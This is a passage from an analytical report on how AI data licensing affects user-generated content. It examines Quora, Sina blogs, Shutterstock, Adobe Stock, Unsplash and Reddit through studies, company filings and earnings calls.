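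Evidence about enforcement comes mostly from people who advise websites. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, collected reports that an August update had caught mass-generated AI pages. GSQi's *August 2026 Google spam update case studies* describes a shopping-referral site that disappeared from the results for more than 14,000 queries. A detection tool typically gave the text at the bottom of its pages a 97% or higher probability of being AI-generated. Another affected site had over 1.5 million pages in Google's index. These cases show what kind of site Google demotes, but not how many similar sites it missed.

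### Quora paid for the questions

Quora's Partner Program, which began in 2018, paid invited users for asking questions, based on the traffic each question generated. It paid nothing to the people who wrote the answers, although a question is of little use without a good answer.

Quora knew that people were searching for things nobody had yet asked about on its site. William Gunn, its head of communications, said its Partner Program was meant to get good answers written to those questions, according to TechCrunch's *Quora is shutting down the English version of its Partner Program* (2022). Demand Media had used search data to find such gaps and hired writers to fill them, whereas Quora paid people to find the gaps and relied on volunteers to write the answers.

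Quora said that the partners it paid to ask questions wrote tens of millions of them over four years, and that these questions helped writers find something to answer and readers find what they were looking for. The number is good evidence that people asked more when they were paid to, but much weaker evidence that readers benefited, because it doesn't separate new questions from rewordings of old ones or from questions that someone would soon have asked for free.

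The pay rule gave partners a reason to post the same question in different words. A question takes seconds to write, and two versions might catch two different searches, as with eHow's credit card articles. Partners also earned the same whether or not they wanted to know the answer. It would take a comparison of paid and unpaid questions to establish how often partners padded the site like this and whether the average question got worse. The complaints TechCrunch reported were about money, with some users considering their earnings poor even when their posts drew notable traffic.

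Quora closed the English program on September 1, 2022, and let existing questions earn until the end of that month. It kept the program running in other languages, including German, Japanese and Hindi, because those versions of the site were newer and still needed more questions. This supports Quora's explanation that the program was meant to build up a supply of questions and that the English site had enough. If Quora had been worried mainly about bad questions, it might have closed the program everywhere. But Quora gave this explanation to the people it was about to stop paying, so it had good reason to call the program a success.

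### When bloggers got half the advertising money

In September 2007, Sina announced that it would put advertisements on participating blogs and give the bloggers half the revenue. It had kept the plan secret, so bloggers could not adjust beforehand. In *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, Sun and Zhu (2013) used the announcement to test the old criticism that advertising leads everyone to produce the same popular material.

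They collected 4.4 million posts written between May 2007 and January 2009 by 4,200 bloggers who joined the program and 26,974 who did not. Each month they ranked the tags on posts by page views and counted a post as popular if it carried one of the top 150. They then compared how the two groups changed. Anything that affected all bloggers, such as the Sichuan earthquake or the Beijing Olympics, should show up in both groups.

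| Average | Joined: before the announcement | Joined: after applications opened | Did not join: before | Did not join: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts on popular topics | 27.9% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Characters per post | 1,003 | 1,088 | 534 | 419 |
| Pictures per post | 0.39 | 2.44 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The gap between the groups in popular posts grew by about 13 percentage points, from 15.8 to 28.7, which matches Sun and Zhu's main statistical estimate. About half of the shift was toward three subjects: the stock market, celebrities and sexually suggestive material.

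The study's main weakness is that bloggers chose whether to join. Those who joined already wrote about popular subjects more than twice as often as those who didn't, and they may have been moving further in that direction anyway. To address this, Sun and Zhu predicted who would join from each blogger's time on the site and past posting frequency, since both helped a blog reach the minimum audience. That works only if neither is connected to a change in topics in any other way, and frequent posters might simply be more ambitious. Estimates from the paper's other methods range from 7 to 16 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction was the same in every estimate, and it persisted when they included only bloggers who had qualified before the announcement.

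Quality also rose. Participants' posts became longer and had more pictures relative to other bloggers' posts, and readers bookmarked them more often. These increases remained after Sun and Zhu controlled for the change in topics. Bookmarks are probably the best of these measures, because bloggers couldn't see who had saved a post and so couldn't trade favors. Length and pictures measure effort, and a longer post about stocks may be no more accurate than a short one. In the raw averages, more than half of the relative gain in length came from other bloggers writing shorter posts.

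The payments that produced this were small. A blog needed 700 page views a week to qualify, and Sina initially paid 4.5 yuan (about 69 cents) per thousand advertisement views. If each page view counted once, a blogger at the minimum earned about $2 a month and waited more than seven months to reach the 100 yuan that Sina required before paying out. Yet bloggers whose audiences were below the minimum before the announcement shifted toward popular topics more than those above it. They may have hoped for a much larger audience, or just wanted to qualify. *Content Contribution for Revenue Sharing and Reputation in Social Media* (Tang, Gu and Whinston, 2012) proposes that exposure and reputation are contributors' main incentives, with shared revenue as an extra. In Sina's program, bloggers gained more of all three by attracting a bigger audience.

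The shift toward stock market posts grew slightly with each month a blogger spent in the program, as did most of the quality measures, apparently because bloggers kept learning what worked.

### What carries over to AI licensing

Learning of that kind requires feedback, which search provided for each page. Demand Media could compare the income from "how to" titles with the income from "history of" titles and commission articles accordingly. It also calculated a rate of return on everything it published in each quarter. A platform that sells an AI developer its whole archive of millions of posts for a flat fee has no comparable way to learn which posts the buyer valued. Fine adjustments like eHow's reworded titles are therefore unlikely under a bulk license.

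Platforms could still make broader changes, because they can fill gaps in their content without a score for every page. Quora only needed to know what people were searching for. If an AI developer told a forum that it wanted more medical questions or more conversations in Hindi, the forum could promote those posts or pay users to write them. Sina's experience suggests that even a small payment might be enough.

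Contributors would need a reason to respond, though. Demand Media, Quora and Sina all paid the people who made the content, but most licensing deals pay only the platform. The platform would have to pass the incentive on, perhaps with something like LinkedIn's badges. A blogger who gets nothing from a license has no more reason to change subjects than Sina's bloggers had before the payments began in September 2007.

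Usage payments are much closer to search. A publisher that learned which of its pages AI products cited could rebuild Demand Media's formula with citations in place of searches, and AI can now write the articles for far less than $15. How closely publishers can copy the formula depends on what the buyer reveals, and Google reveals very little in its test program.

Correction also works differently under data licensing. When Google's Panda update changed search rankings in April 2011, eHow quickly lost visitors and Demand Media had to react. An AI developer that finds poor material in a licensed collection can leave it out of the next training set, but the models it has already trained will still have learned from it, and the platform may notice nothing until the contract comes up for renewal. Even in search, where anyone could see the results and complain, Demand Media had almost five years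 before Panda.

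## Stock image libraries: Shutterstock, Adobe Stock and Unsplash

Stock image libraries sell photographs, illustrations and video clips that contributors upload. Most customers want a picture for an advertisement, a website or an article, so the libraries have traditionally rejected anything a designer would not use. In 2023 Shutterstock, one of the largest, began accepting some of that material for AI developers and told its contributors why. Few other platforms have documented a change in moderation so openly.

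### A second way into Shutterstock

Until June 2023, Shutterstock rejected photographs that fell below its technical standards, such as blurred or badly lit ones. According to Shutterstock's *Content Publishing Standards and Policy Updates*, the company would reject submissions only on legal or intellectual-property grounds starting June 26. Photographs that passed the legal checks but failed the technical ones would go into a separate collection for data licensing. Shutterstock extended the rule to video in summer 2024.

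The current rules are slightly stricter. Under Shutterstock's *Photo and Video Quality Requirements*, software and people review submissions. If a photo or video meets every requirement, both ordinary customers and AI developers can license it. If it meets the legal and metadata (descriptive information such as keywords) requirements but not the quality standard, only AI developers can license it. Shutterstock rejects anything with a legal problem, faulty metadata or an "egregious" flaw.

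Many faults keep a picture out of the ordinary marketplace, including poor focus, graininess, dust on the lens, tilted horizons, a photographer's reflection in someone's sunglasses, stains on clothing, carelessly arranged food and dirty fingernails. Some of these damage the image itself. Others only make the scene less attractive to an advertiser, and a picture of a tidy plate of food is no better than one of a messy plate for training a computer to recognize food.

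Shutterstock accepts some pictures only for AI buyers and lists them in a part of the contributor's account called the Data Catalog. Contributors' other pictures are also available to AI buyers unless they opt out. Shutterstock started selling datasets in July 2021, relying on a clause in its terms that lets it develop new products, and did not offer an opt-out until January 2023. Opting out applies only to future datasets. Since August 2024, contributors have been able to opt out separately for images and video. Shutterstock keeps the review results of people who have opted out so that it can offer their substandard pictures to AI buyers if they opt back in.

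Shutterstock tailors each dataset to the customer, usually around a theme such as food, travel or self-driving vehicles. It supplies descriptions and keywords with the pictures, and sometimes locations or the age, gender and race of the people shown. It leaves out its premium Offset images, its premium Select video and its best editorial pictures, which its ordinary customers can buy. AI developers can, however, license photographs that were too flawed for those customers.

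### Why this counts as content shaping

The timing of Shutterstock's change to its review is consistent with a licensing motive. The company had already been selling datasets for two years, and it had announced partnerships with OpenAI and the electronics company LG in late 2022. It also told contributors that it changed the rules to "expand the breadth of content that can be used specifically for datasets".

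The change also cost Shutterstock very little. The company kept the technical standards for its creative marketplace, so a designer searching for a picture of a beach would not have to scroll past blurred ones. The loss of ordinary revenue (l in the earlier formula) was close to zero, so even a very small licensing business could justify the change. Shutterstock was already reviewing every upload, so the main extra expense was probably storage.

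This separation resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to divide tasks that need different incentives. It works for a stock library because customers find pictures by searching a catalog, and Shutterstock can keep two catalogs. A discussion forum could not as easily accept posts only for AI developers, because people write posts for other people to read.

The Data Catalog also partly resembles Luo and colleagues' model, in which a creator with no customers stays on a platform as a supplier of training data. At Shutterstock, this applies to individual pictures rather than to creators. A photographer might sell her sharp photos to magazines while her blurred ones are available only to AI developers.

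### Payment by volume

Shutterstock's Contributor Fund pays contributors for the use of their content in AI training. When a customer licenses a dataset, contributors together receive an average of 20% of the revenue. Shutterstock divides that money in proportion to the volume of each person's content and metadata in the dataset.

Suppose an AI developer pays $1 million for a dataset of 5 million photographs. Contributors would share $200,000, or 4 cents a photograph, so a contributor with 1,000 photographs in the dataset would earn $40. Under its published rule, Shutterstock would pay contributors by volume, whatever payment it negotiates with the buyer, so a photograph that failed the focus check would earn the same 4 cents as one that took a day to set up.

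Contributors will most likely respond to these payments by uploading more of the pictures they already have and spending less time choosing the best. Photographers have thousands of pictures that they never uploaded because Shutterstock would have rejected them. Adding keywords to these takes some time, but the pictures are already taken. Photographers have little reason to take blurred pictures on purpose for this money.

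Contributors can't do much beyond that, because Shutterstock tells them so little about what the fund is paying for. It pools the dataset money with earnings from its AI image generator and pays out only when enough has accumulated. Contributors see a sum in their earnings summary, but no list of which pictures went into which dataset. Sina's bloggers could learn which subjects paid by watching their page views, whereas a Shutterstock contributor whose payment doubles can't tell whether AI developers wanted her street scenes or her pictures of dogs.

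In its announcements, Shutterstock does not say how many pictures have entered through the new route, or whether contributors began uploading more after June 2023. The evidence that Shutterstock changed its moderation is very strong, but the contributors' response is still a prediction from the payment rule. A sudden rise in uploads would not confirm that prediction unless it was concentrated in pictures that failed the quality standard, because Shutterstock also relaxed some of its paperwork for ordinary submissions in April 2023, which could have increased uploads too.

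### Whether a blurred photo is worse data

Shutterstock's defenders could reply that a bad stock photograph may be good training data. Many of the uses Shutterstock lists for its datasets support this. Software that searches the pictures on a phone has to recognize a cat in a dim, crooked snapshot, and a self-driving car has to recognize a pedestrian through a dirty lens. A model trained only on professional pictures might do worse at both. Ordinary stock photography also misrepresents how people live by showing clean shirts and well-arranged dinners, so accepting rejected photographs could make the collection more realistic.

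The case is weaker for an image generator. Its users mostly want attractive pictures, and a model trained on many blurred photographs that aren't labeled as blurred may produce blurred pictures. Labels would let a developer use the flawed pictures for some purposes and omit them for others. Shutterstock adds technical information and machine-generated labels to some datasets, but does not list the result of its quality review among them. Since it assembles each dataset to suit the customer, a developer could presumably ask for only the better pictures.

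The reply is convincing about blur, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about paying by volume. Flawed pictures pass review because they are legal to sell and not hopelessly bad, and the review doesn't test whether a model would learn anything from the flaws. Ten nearly identical blurred photographs of the same wall could pass, and the buyer would have to notice them and leave them out. The buyer can probably do this well, since it can measure its model's performance with and without them.

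The creative marketplace kept its standards, but this reassures only its customers, because AI models learn from the dataset, which includes pictures that failed those standards. Shutterstock's public website doesn't show these pictures, so anyone who judged the training data by browsing it would get too favorable an impression.

### The ban on AI-generated uploads

Shutterstock does not accept AI-generated pictures from contributors, although it offers customers its own AI image generator. Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* gives two reasons for the ban. Contributors must be able to prove that they own what they submit, and Shutterstock believes nobody can own an image from a model that draws on many artists' work. The company also wants to be sure those artists have been paid, but it usually can't verify which model produced an image.

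The ban benefits AI developers, who might otherwise pay for the output of other companies' models believing it was photography. It also makes it harder to exploit volume payments by using an image generator to produce pictures far faster than a photographer could, the danger Chaimanowong saw in funds like Shutterstock's. But neither of the company's stated reasons concerns the quality of its datasets, and the ban could also protect its own generator from competition. The ban is therefore much weaker evidence of content shaping than the Data Catalog.

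The ban's effectiveness depends on how well Shutterstock can detect generated images, and the policy does not describe how it identifies them. The 2023 change may have made the ban a little harder to enforce. Under the old rules, a reviewer could reject a strangely distorted picture for poor quality without deciding whether it was generated. Now the same picture might qualify for data licensing, unless the reviewer recognizes it as generated or considers the flaw egregious.

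### How much the licensing is worth

Shutterstock reports AI licensing as part of a revenue line called Data, Distribution and Services. The company says in its annual report that this line covers access to metadata for training AI models and custom production by its studios. edgar.tools, which summarizes company filings, also lists the distribution of animated GIFs through Shutterstock's subsidiary Giphy. The line's total is therefore probably higher than what AI developers pay.

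Shutterstock (2026) attributed a 6% rise in its total revenue in 2025 to double-digit growth in Data, Distribution and Services. The following year was much worse. In its first-quarter results, Shutterstock (2026) blamed a slow start for its ordinary content business and the timing of when it could record revenue from data licensing deals. In the third quarter, revenue from Data, Distribution and Services fell 76% from a year earlier to $15.8 million, and revenue from ordinary content fell 19% to $158.1 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026).

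Those percentages imply that the line's share of Shutterstock's revenue fell from about a quarter to 9% in a year. Licensing could have justified rules that ordinary customers noticeably disliked when it brought in a quarter of revenue, but at 9% it would only just reach the threshold in the earlier example. The Data Catalog makes sense at either level because it takes so little away from anyone else.

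Shutterstock's ordinary business also shrank, with subscribers falling from 1,060,000 to 890,000 in a year and paid downloads from 111.7 million to 90.9 million, but its licensing revenue shrank faster. This complicates the idea that a platform becomes more dependent on licensing as AI products draw away its audience. A few large contracts can move revenue from one period to another, so one bad quarter doesn't mean that AI developers have lost interest. But a company with such irregular licensing income takes a risk if it remakes its main product to suit them.

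Shutterstock has tried to sell AI developers more kinds of material. In March, Shutterstock (2026) announced that it was adding templates, fonts, long videos, podcast material and science images to its training datasets, and that it would keep adding categories to meet model builders' needs. It named OpenAI, the image-generation company Black Forest Labs, the video company Runway and the audio company ElevenLabs among those it supports. Daniel Mandell, who runs the licensing business, argued that developers need a "continuous flow of fresh data" because they have to keep retraining their models. Mandell was trying to sell them that data, so the argument is better evidence of Shutterstock's strategy than of what developers need. If the argument is right, though, Shutterstock will care more about what contributors upload next year than it would if developers wanted only the existing archive.

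### Adobe pays for clips made to order

Adobe runs a stock library, Adobe Stock, and trains its own image and video generators, called Firefly, so it can ask contributors directly for the training material it lacks. In April 2024, PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that Adobe was training on its own library and filling the gaps by paying contributors 6 to 16 cents per photograph and an average of $2.62 per minute of video. The video was meant to help Adobe develop a video generator. The video rate falls within the range that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found elsewhere in the market.

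Adobe calls these commissions Missions. Its *MISSION* brief on farm animals, with a deadline of June 3, 2024, asked for 100 to 150 video clips of one type of animal in each submission. Each clip had to last 10 to 30 seconds and show a single action or scene. Adobe wanted horizontal video, with a mix of close-ups and wider shots, and did not need sound or retouching. It ruled out people, visible farm logos, blurred shots and anything made with generative AI. Contributors had to title each submission with a description of the animal and what it was doing, such as a brown cow with white spots grazing in a green field.

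A contributor could submit up to five sets. No more than three could show the same animals, and those had to be filmed in different settings. Adobe warned that it would reject sets with too many similar clips. These limits address a weakness of paying by volume, since the easiest way to make 100 clips is to film one animal continuously and cut up the recording.

Adobe paid a fixed amount for each accepted set, regardless of length. The smallest set it would accept, with 100 clips of 10 seconds, lasts just under 17 minutes, while the largest lasts 75 minutes. At the average per-minute rate that Bloomberg reported, these would be worth about $44 and $197, but a contributor would earn the same for either. Anyone trying to earn the most per hour would therefore submit sets close to the minimum length.

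The current terms leave much of the risk with contributors. Adobe offers Missions only to selected people, for projects "such as for AI and machine learning", and limits the number of submissions. Rejected submissions count toward the limit, so someone who is allowed five and has two rejected can't replace them. Adobe also won't accept pictures or clips that are already on Adobe Stock, so contributors can't be paid again for work they have sold there, although they can submit unpublished work from their archives.

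For briefs that involve people, Adobe's guidelines call for natural poses, realistic lighting and a diverse cast, and recommend that subjects not look directly into the camera. A developer that trains on this material would be using staged scenes meant to look natural. These pictures may well be better than ordinary stock photography, but Adobe's judgment about what looks authentic affects them before any training begins.

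Missions are the clearest example of AI money creating content that might otherwise not exist, because every step is visible, from Adobe deciding and describing what it needs to checking the work and paying the person who made it. They are weaker evidence about platforms that sell to outside buyers, because those platforms may have to guess what the buyers want. The effect on Adobe's public library is uncertain. Contributors can upload their best Mission material to Adobe Stock after the review, so ordinary customers probably see some of it, but Adobe's terms and briefs give no figures.

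Adobe was developing a video generator, and its brief excluded blurred clips. Shutterstock, which sells to developers of many kinds of systems, found a use for blurred pictures. Developers may therefore pay for blurred images or reject them, depending on what they are building.

### Unsplash photographers received nothing

The best evidence on how contributors react when their images are used to train AI comes from Unsplash, a stock site with about 6 million free images. In the summer of 2020, it released a dataset of 25,000 images that companies could use to train commercial AI systems. It did not pay the photographers or let them opt out.

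Christian Peukert and four colleagues studied what happened next in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024). Their revised version of May 2025, retitled *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, compares 8,298 photographers whose work was in the dataset with a control group of 3,754 whose work was not. If the first group supplied the whole dataset, each photographer contributed only three images on average.

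The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, so Peukert and colleagues compared how each changed afterwards, as Sun and Zhu had done with Sina's bloggers. They found that the affected photographers uploaded 37% to 38% fewer images than they would have otherwise. These photographers were also more likely to delete their accounts. The results imply that about 4.5% did so, compared with 3.8% of the control group (the text of the paper swaps these two figures). That difference amounts to about 60 people, so most of the fall in uploads must have come from photographers who kept their accounts and posted less.

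Unsplash contributors did not generally try to withdraw images that had already been released in its dataset. Those images were more likely than others to remain on the site, perhaps because deleting them would not have recovered the copies that developers already had. After Stack Overflow's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, some users tried to delete their old posts.

### Why the photographers uploaded less

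Nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less, so the explanation has to be inferred from the results. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account of the study from Esade, the business school of co-author Alexander Staub, describes several patterns that point to AI. Photographers with more images in the dataset reacted more strongly. The fall in uploads also grew after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became widely available and many more people learned what such datasets were for.

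Professional photographers responded more than amateurs. They have more to lose if an AI model can produce similar pictures, and more reason to follow news about AI. Affected photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that does not allow AI training on its images. This suggests some of them wanted to control how others used their work, though they may have had other reasons to join.

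Peukert and colleagues also looked at Instagram, where many of the same photographers post their pictures. If they had lost interest in photography, they would probably have posted less there, and if they had moved their work to Instagram, they would have posted more. The researchers found no significant change, which makes a loss of interest less likely. The photographers may still have shared the missing pictures elsewhere, since Instagram is a poor substitute for a stock library and someone who wanted to be paid might have gone to Shutterstock or Adobe Stock.

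The main uncertainty is whether the control group provides a fair comparison, because Unsplash did not choose photographers for the dataset at random. If it tended to choose people whose activity was about to decline for some other reason, that decline would be wrongly attributed to the release. The pandemic would also distort the comparison if travel limits restricted the photographers in the dataset more than the others. These problems are less worrying because the two groups behaved similarly before the release, and neither problem would easily explain why the gap widened in late 2022. The evidence on the effect of having more images in the dataset is less conclusive, because photographers with more images may also have differed in how active or successful they were.

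The release changed the mix of pictures as well as their number. According to Esade, over three years it reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by around 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. These changes are small for a site of that size, but the dataset contained less than 0.5% of its images, and Unsplash had not changed its rules on what photographers could upload. A platform that makes its content available for training can therefore change what people contribute without intending to, and the change may make the content less useful to AI developers.

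Unsplash's experience is weak evidence of what paid contributors would do. Shutterstock and Adobe pay people whose pictures they use for training, and Shutterstock also lets them opt out. Payment might bring back the missing uploads, or it might attract different ones, such as large numbers of leftover photographs from people who don't mind how anyone uses them. The professionals who reacted most strongly at Unsplash might not return for a few cents a picture. Shutterstock could investigate this by comparing its records of what contributors uploaded before and after their first payment from the fund, and before and after opting out.

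For most other platforms that license their content, Unsplash is the closer precedent, since they don't pay contributors either.

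## Reddit

Like Unsplash in 2020, Reddit pays its contributors nothing when AI developers license their work. Its users write posts and comments in hundreds of thousands of communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators write the rules and remove whatever breaks them. The company sets a smaller number of rules for the whole site and runs the home feed, where most people find things to read. So even if an AI developer told Reddit exactly what it wanted, the company would control only part of the response. Reddit is a listed company and publishes its accounts every quarter, which gives outsiders a rough idea of how strong its motive to shape content is.

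### What the licenses earn

In January 2024, Reddit signed licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million (Fortune, 2024). In the prospectus for its stock market debut, Reddit said the contracts had terms of two to three years and that it expected to recognize at least $66.4 million in revenue from them in 2024.

Reddit doesn't report licensing income separately. It includes that income in "other revenue", along with sales of virtual goods and, according to PPC Land, premium subscriptions.

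| Period | Total revenue | Other revenue | Other revenue's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $804 million | about $16 million | 2% |
| 2024 | $1.30 billion | $115 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $2.20 billion | about $141 million | 6.4% |
| January to September 2026 | $2.36 billion | about $129 million | 5.5% |

The 2023 figure is a rough estimate of annual revenue from subscriptions and virtual goods, because the big licensing contracts had not yet started. If subscriptions and virtual goods still earn about $16 million a year, licensing earned roughly $100 million in 2024 and $125 million in 2025.

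Licensing income has grown, but advertising has grown much faster. Other revenue, which includes licensing, was $28.1 million in the second quarter of 2024, or 10% of the total, according to Dataconomy. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $48 million, or 5.4%, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Advertising revenue rose by $85 million in the three months before that, more than the total for other revenue. By the earlier formula, a rule change that raised licensing income by a fifth would have paid off in mid-2024 if it cost Reddit less than about 2.2% of its advertising revenue. By late 2026, the limit was about 1.1%. Both limits are slightly too high because they treat all other revenue as licensing.

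The quarterly figures also suggest that AI developers have been paying fixed fees. From the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, other revenue stayed between $33 million and $36 million a quarter while advertising revenue more than doubled. Payments that rose with use of the site's content probably wouldn't have stayed so flat. Other revenue has picked up since, growing 35% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. New, smaller licenses might explain this. When an analyst asked in July whether anyone besides Google and OpenAI was buying, Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, answered "Of course" and described an expanding market, but didn't name the buyers.

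### The argument with Google

Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year under a license the two companies announced in February 2024. OpenAI followed in May with an agreement that gave ChatGPT access to Reddit's posts through the same Data API. Neither company published the terms most relevant to Reddit's incentives, such as whether it must deliver a minimum number of new posts or keep machine-written text below some level.

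In 2025, Reddit reportedly wanted Google to agree to dynamic pricing and to help turn visitors who arrive through AI search into contributors. Simply Wall St's *Reddit (RDDT) Is Up After Record Earnings and AI Data Deals* mentions continuing negotiations over a "dynamic usage-based deal".

Payment based on usage would have carried a large risk for Reddit. Reddit appeared in more than 14% of ChatGPT's responses at its September 2025 peak and in 2% by the end of the month, according to measurements by the tracking firm Promptwatch reported in Invezz (2025). If OpenAI had paid per citation, Reddit's income from OpenAI would have fallen by more than four-fifths in a few weeks. A drop that fast more likely came from a change in how ChatGPT chose its sources than from anything Reddit's users had written, so better moderation would not have prevented it.

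In July 2026 it was unclear whether Reddit would keep licensing its posts to Google at all. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew, because Google's AI answers were taking its traffic and $60 million no longer seemed enough. Analysts pressed Huffman about this on the July 30 earnings call (Reddit, 2026), and one noted that renewals were due around the first quarter of 2027. Huffman said "the range of outcomes is wide". He treated training, ordinary search links and AI summaries as separate decisions, and said he wanted any partner to bring people into Reddit.

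He also said that AI developers use the posts for training, for grounding, as a search index, and for post-training, the later stage that adjusts a model's behavior. In post-training, he said, Reddit helps "to teach models how to talk". That use is a good reason to care whether licensing changes how people on Reddit talk, but his claim is also part of a sales pitch, since he wants developers to pay for each use.

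Reddit's shares then fell 21%, their worst drop up to that point. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributed the fall to the company's failure to announce a new licensing agreement. If that is right, investors valued a dollar of licensing revenue more than a dollar of advertising revenue, which would lower the threshold for content shaping. But PPC Land (2026) linked the first part of the fall to weak search traffic, and on the call, LightShed Partners analyst Rich Greenfield told Huffman that the stock was down because investors thought Reddit had a "user problem". The next quarter supports Greenfield's explanation. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes how the shares fell 29% in a day after Reddit warned that it was losing visitors from Google, even though growth in other revenue had sped up.

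Traffic matters more to Reddit than Google's licensing fee. The fee, reported to be $60 million, is about 2% of Reddit's $3.09 billion in revenue over the four quarters to September 2026. Rijo reports that people who log in or use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. That leaves at most about $580 million a year from everyone else, many of whom arrive through search. Losing a tenth of that would roughly cancel Google's fee.

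As of early December 2026, Reddit had apparently announced neither the renewal nor the end of Google's license. The risk of losing the whole contract could be a strong incentive to shape content, but the public argument is about price and visitors. Neither side has publicly complained about the kind of content people post, so Reddit would gain little in these talks by changing it.

### Charging for access in 2023

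Reddit most clearly changed a policy because of AI in April 2023, before any of these contracts, when it announced that large users of its API would have to pay. Huffman told The New York Times that Reddit's data was valuable and that the company didn't need to give it to some of the world's largest companies for free. The price from July was 24 cents per thousand requests. Christian Selig, who made Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year and shut the app down.

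Moderators relied on such apps, and in June more than 8,000 communities closed to the public in protest. Reddit warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their communities closed. Some communities reopened with absurd rules. For a while r/pics, one of the largest photo communities, accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver.

Huffman's stated reason is very direct evidence of an AI motive. Advertising could also explain much of the policy, because apps like Apollo didn't show Reddit's ads and Reddit was preparing to go public. If Reddit had cared only about AI developers, it could have charged them without charging the apps.

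Either way, the policy controlled who could copy Reddit's posts and left the rules for writing them unchanged. The same is true of Reddit's later steps to protect its data, such as suing Anthropic and Perplexity in 2025 and restricting the Internet Archive's copies of the site. These steps make a license worth more, but they don't count as content shaping. During the protest, users posted thousands of pictures of John Oliver, which changed the site's content at least briefly, but presumably not in a way any AI developer wanted.

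### Moderators, bots and AI-written posts

In September 2025 Reddit announced that one person could moderate no more than five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors, and that only one of the five could have more than a million. Reddit said communities would be more distinctive if the same few people didn't run so many of them.

The limit was more likely a response to the protest than to demand for training data. The protest had shown how much damage a small number of volunteers could do to the business, and the limit spreads that power among more people. An AI developer might well prefer the limit too, since twenty communities should yield more varied conversation if they don't all have the same moderators. But Reddit did not mention licensing, and the limit took effect when other revenue was barely growing.

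Selling data to AI developers may have given Reddit a reason to check that its users are human. In May 2025 Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the company would use outside services to do this without collecting people's names. A few days earlier, news had broken that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a debating community, to see whether the comments could change readers' minds. Text from bots is a problem for an AI developer that believes it is buying human conversation, and Reddit had been selling its posts as human conversation for more than a year.

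Readers and advertisers also dislike bots. Advertisers gain nothing from showing ads to bots, and Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told investors in July 2026 that advertisers valued the site because their customers increasingly wanted human advice. On the same call, Huffman called Reddit "the antidote to an automated web", and PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026) reports that he used the phrase when publicly criticizing Google. Reddit would therefore have good reason to check effectively for bots even if it didn't license its data.

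Reddit could also have satisfied AI developers by removing suspected bots only from the feed it sells, much as Shutterstock keeps a separate catalog for datasets. Users would then not have had to prove they were human. Reddit's decision to check people on the public site suggests that it was thinking at least as much about the site's readers as about AI developers. Licensing may have helped to pay for the checks or made them stricter, but that would be hard to show from outside the company.

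Reddit has mostly let each community decide whether to allow AI-written posts by real people. Many communities have banned or restricted them since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The license fees probably don't explain these rules, because moderators get no share of the fees and have to remove the posts that the bans don't deter. Moderators generally complain that such posts are dull or dishonest. They particularly worry about covert marketing, since marketers have their own reasons to want their content to reach AI models.

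Reddit itself has added a great deal of machine-generated text by publishing automatic translations of existing threads to attract readers abroad. Huffman told investors that Google had been sending fewer people to these pages, and in October he cited their lower rankings as one possible cause of falling traffic. If Reddit were cleaning up its site for AI developers, it would have little reason to fill it with translated copies. Developers who license the API can presumably tell a translation from an original, but anyone scraping the public pages may not be able to.

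### The feed, and paying for posts

A company can change what people write, without telling them, by changing how it ranks posts. Reddit was rebuilding its home feed in 2026, and Huffman told investors that the feed's models were much smaller than the best available, took days to update where competitors' took hours or minutes, and drew on only about a tenth of users' activity. The feed could recommend only posts from the past week, although much of the archive, such as parenting advice and book reviews, doesn't go out of date.

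The stated purpose was growth, by turning weekly visitors into daily ones. Reddit reported that the updated feed had already increased how often people returned and posted. More posts give Reddit more to license, and old threads that return to the feed might collect newer and better answers, so AI developers could benefit too. But advertisers pay for daily visitors, and that motive is enough to explain what Huffman described.

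Another part of the plan suggests a motive other than licensing. Reddit was adding video to comments and working out how to show more of it in the home feed. Developers of video models might want this, but Reddit's pitch to AI companies is based on written discussion, and every video in the feed takes the place of a thread. Advertisers had a clear interest in video, and Wong said that revenue from ads sold for video views had more than doubled in a year.

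Reddit also began paying some users in September 2023, four months before the first big licensing contracts. Under its Contributor Program, they can earn up to a dollar for each unit of "gold" that other users award their posts, if they have enough karma, a score based mostly on upvotes. Reddit presented this as a reward for good contributions, but the program also gave people a reason to buy gold.

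The program could have passed an AI developer's preferences on to contributors, which most licensing deals have no way to do. As designed, it passes on the preferences of other users. Someone hoping to earn money has an incentive to write what those users reward, which is probably jokes, posts about rescued animals and dramatic stories more often than careful answers about plumbing. The votes behind karma can later serve as training labels, so the program may still affect AI models, but only as a side effect. If Reddit began paying people when an AI product cited their comments, contributors would have a direct incentive to write what AI products cite.

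### What Google's AI summaries did to the comments

The best evidence that AI has changed what people write on Reddit comes from Google's AI Overviews, not from Reddit's rules. These summaries appear above ordinary search results and link to their sources. Google launched them across the United States in May 2024 and in six more countries, including India and the United Kingdom, on August 15.

Google doesn't let its AI summaries cite sexually explicit material, although it still appears in ordinary search results. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used this exclusion as a natural experiment in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. They followed 70,683 general Reddit communities, which the summaries could cite, and 34,329 adult ones, which they couldn't, from January 2024 to July 2025. They counted a community as adult if more than half its posts in December 2023 carried an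 over-18 flag.

| Comments per community per day | Before August 15, 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
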